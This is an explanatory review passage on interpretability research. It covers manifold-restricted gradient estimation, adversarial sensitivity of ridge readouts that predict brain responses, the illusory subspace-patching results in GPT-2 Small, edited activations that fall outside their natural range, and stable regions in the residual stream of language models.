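Kang and colleagues measured the alignment because they wanted to estimate gradients without backpropagation, by adding noise to a layer and observing how the output changes. If a layer has n activations, its manifold spans d directions, and a fraction α of the squared gradient lies in that span, then k noise samples give an estimate whose squared cosine with the true gradient is about

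k/(k + n + 1) with noise in every direction

αk/(k + d + 1) with noise restricted to the manifold

For n = 1,000, d = 50, α = 0.8 and k = 100, these values are 0.09 for unrestricted noise and 0.53 for restricted noise. With unlimited samples they become 1 and 0.8, because restricted noise can't be used to estimate the off-manifold part of the gradient. On CIFAR-10, networks trained with restricted noise were much more accurate than those trained with unrestricted noise, and nearly matched those trained with backpropagation. This is indirect evidence that much of the useful gradient lies along the activation manifold.

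### A ridge readout on a fragile network

Ridge regression on a network's activations gives a model that is insensitive to some changes in those activations, but not necessarily to small changes in the original image. Neuroscientists often build such models by showing the same images to a person and a trained network, then predicting the person's brain responses from the network's activations.

McNeal and Ratan Murty (2025), in *Targeted perturbations reveal brain-like local coding axes*, used 14 trained networks and brain scans of four people who had viewed the same 1,000 images to build models that predict brain responses. The models predicted responses to new images about equally well. But an imperceptible change to an image could drastically shift a prediction, such as a face area's predicted response to a face. A shuffled version of the same change had little effect.

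The activations for 1,000 images span at most 1,000 directions, and changes orthogonal to them don't affect a ridge readout's output. The successful attacks must therefore have moved the activations within that span. The ridge penalty worked as the theory predicts, but only in activation space. The network before the readout still turned a tiny change in the image into an activation change that affected the readout's output. Models built on adversarially trained networks predicted brain responses about as well and were much less sensitive. Perturbations designed for them also tended to work on other models and changed the images in meaningful ways, whereas those designed for standard networks often did not transfer.

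### Misleading edits to activations

Many researchers study how a network works internally by changing its activations. In activation patching, a researcher runs a model on one input, replaces some of its activations with those from another input, and checks whether the output changes accordingly. If it does, the replaced activations seem to carry the information that differs between the inputs. Researchers can patch a whole layer or only one direction in it.

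Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, show that patching a single direction can give the right output for the wrong reason. Their simplest example is a linear network with one input x, three hidden activations (x, 0, x) and output weights (0, 2, 1), so the output is x. Only the third activation contributes to the output. The first varies with x but has no effect on the output, and the second could affect the output but is always zero.

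Now patch along the sum of the first two directions, (1, 1, 0)/√2, taking the value from another input x′. The activations become

((x + x′)/2, (x′ − x)/2, x)

and the output is 2 × (x′ − x)/2 + x = x′. The patch has exactly the effect expected if this direction carried x, although the network never uses it that way. The first activation's variation determines the size of the patch, and the patch switches on the normally silent second activation.

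The illusion depends on the output weight of 2 on the second activation, which never varies. Because the hidden activations always lie along (1, 0, 1), a weak ridge penalty on the output weights would change those weights to about (1/2, 0, 1/2), and the second activation would no longer affect the output. The same patch would then move the output only a quarter of the way from x to x′, through the first activation, which the network would now use. If trained networks were insensitive to directions outside their activation subspace, patching could not create this illusion.

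Makelov and colleagues found the same effect in GPT-2 Small, an early language model from OpenAI. The model had to complete a sentence in which Mary and John go to a shop and John gives something to someone. The right answer is "Mary". They searched for directions that carried information about the order of the names. One search covered the hidden activations of a layer that earlier work had found to play little part in the task, and the other covered the residual stream, the running total of all layers' outputs. A score of 0% means that a patch had no effect, and a score above 100% means that it reversed the model's average preference for the right name.

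| Patch | Hidden layer | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| All activations at that point | −8% | 124% |
| The direction found | 47% | 141% |
| Only the part that the next weights can pass on | 14% | 128% |
| Only the part that the next weights block | 0% | 14% |

In the hidden layer, the direction found had a much larger effect than either of its parts, and replacing the whole layer had no useful effect, which fits the illusion. Such a direction is easy to find because the layer's output weights reduce 3,072 activations to 768 and so completely block at least 2,304 directions. The direction in the residual stream kept most of its effect without its blocked part, and further tests supported the view that it really carries the information.

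The 14% in the table also shows that the silent part's activations varied a little between the sentences, so GPT-2's illusion is evidence of sensitivity to low-variance directions rather than strictly unused ones.

### How often edited activations leave their usual range

In *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) show that the problem extends well beyond one kind of patching. They prove that exhaustively patching coordinates eventually produces activations outside the natural range, unless that range is a box aligned with the axes. For example, suppose a layer's natural activations fill a disc of radius 1. Patching the first coordinate of (1, 0) into (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is outside the disc because it lies 1.41 from the centre.

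They also compared natural activations with ones edited by three common methods, including sparse autoencoders, which rebuild an activation from a few learned directions. For all three, the edited activations differed more from the natural ones than the natural ones did from each other.

A difference between edited and natural activations doesn't undermine a claim about the network's overall output if it leaves that output unchanged. Otherwise, it can activate parts of the network that natural inputs never use. Grant and colleagues build a small ReLU network with two types of activation for class A, (1, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1, 0), and two for class B. They convert a B activation to A by adding the difference between the class averages, a common technique. The predicted class changes as intended, but for one of the two types the change comes entirely from a neuron that is inactive for every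 natural input. In an extended version of the network, the edit also makes a third class easier to trigger, but this shows up only in certain contexts, so a researcher who tested only other contexts would miss it.

One proposed safeguard moves each edited activation to the nearest weighted average of natural ones. In the example, this gives (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0), halfway between the two natural A activations, and the unwanted neuron switches off. But the network's score for this point is zero, so the network does not classify it as A either. An average of natural activations can lie outside the region that natural activations occupy, just as the midpoint of two points on a circle lies inside the circle rather than on it.

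Grant and colleagues propose a training penalty on the distance between an edited activation and the average of natural activations with the intended properties. In a seven-billion-parameter language model, a small penalty brought the edited activations closer to the natural ones without making the edits less successful. In a simulated task, it cut the difference between edited and natural activations from 0.032 to 0.007, and the edits also worked better on new classes. However, the penalty relies on averages, so it has the same weakness as the projection. Grant and colleagues acknowledge that activations closer to the natural range can still trigger hidden pathways.

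### Stable regions in language models

Language models also seem to tolerate some sizeable changes to their activations. Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024), in *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, took pairs of unrelated ten-token prompts and moved the activations after the first layer in a straight line from one prompt's values to the other's. They measured how much the model's final activations had changed at 50 points along the line.

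In trained models, the output typically changed little at first, then jumped, then changed little again. Janiak and colleagues interpret this as crossing from one stable region to another. The jump was sharper in larger models and after more training. In models with random weights, the change was close to linear. The experiments used models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters from two families, OLMo and Qwen2. Several other families gave similar results, but Google's Gemma did not. For pairs of very similar prompts in the smallest Qwen2 model, the change was also close to linear, which Janiak and colleagues attribute to both prompts lying in the same region.

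This insensitivity differs from that of a ridge model, which is insensitive to movement of any distance orthogonal to its data. These models are insensitive to limited movement towards other natural activations. The straight line between two activations lies in the span of natural activations, so the experiment does not test orthogonal directions. The results are therefore compatible with those of Makelov and colleagues, whose edits changed the output through directions that natural activations hardly use.

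Stable regions create the opposite problem for gradient-based explanations. The gradient is small within a flat region, even along a direction that would completely change the prediction a little further on. Such an explanation could therefore give that direction a low score. Projecting the gradient onto the tangent space would not help, because the model becomes sensitive only further along that direction.
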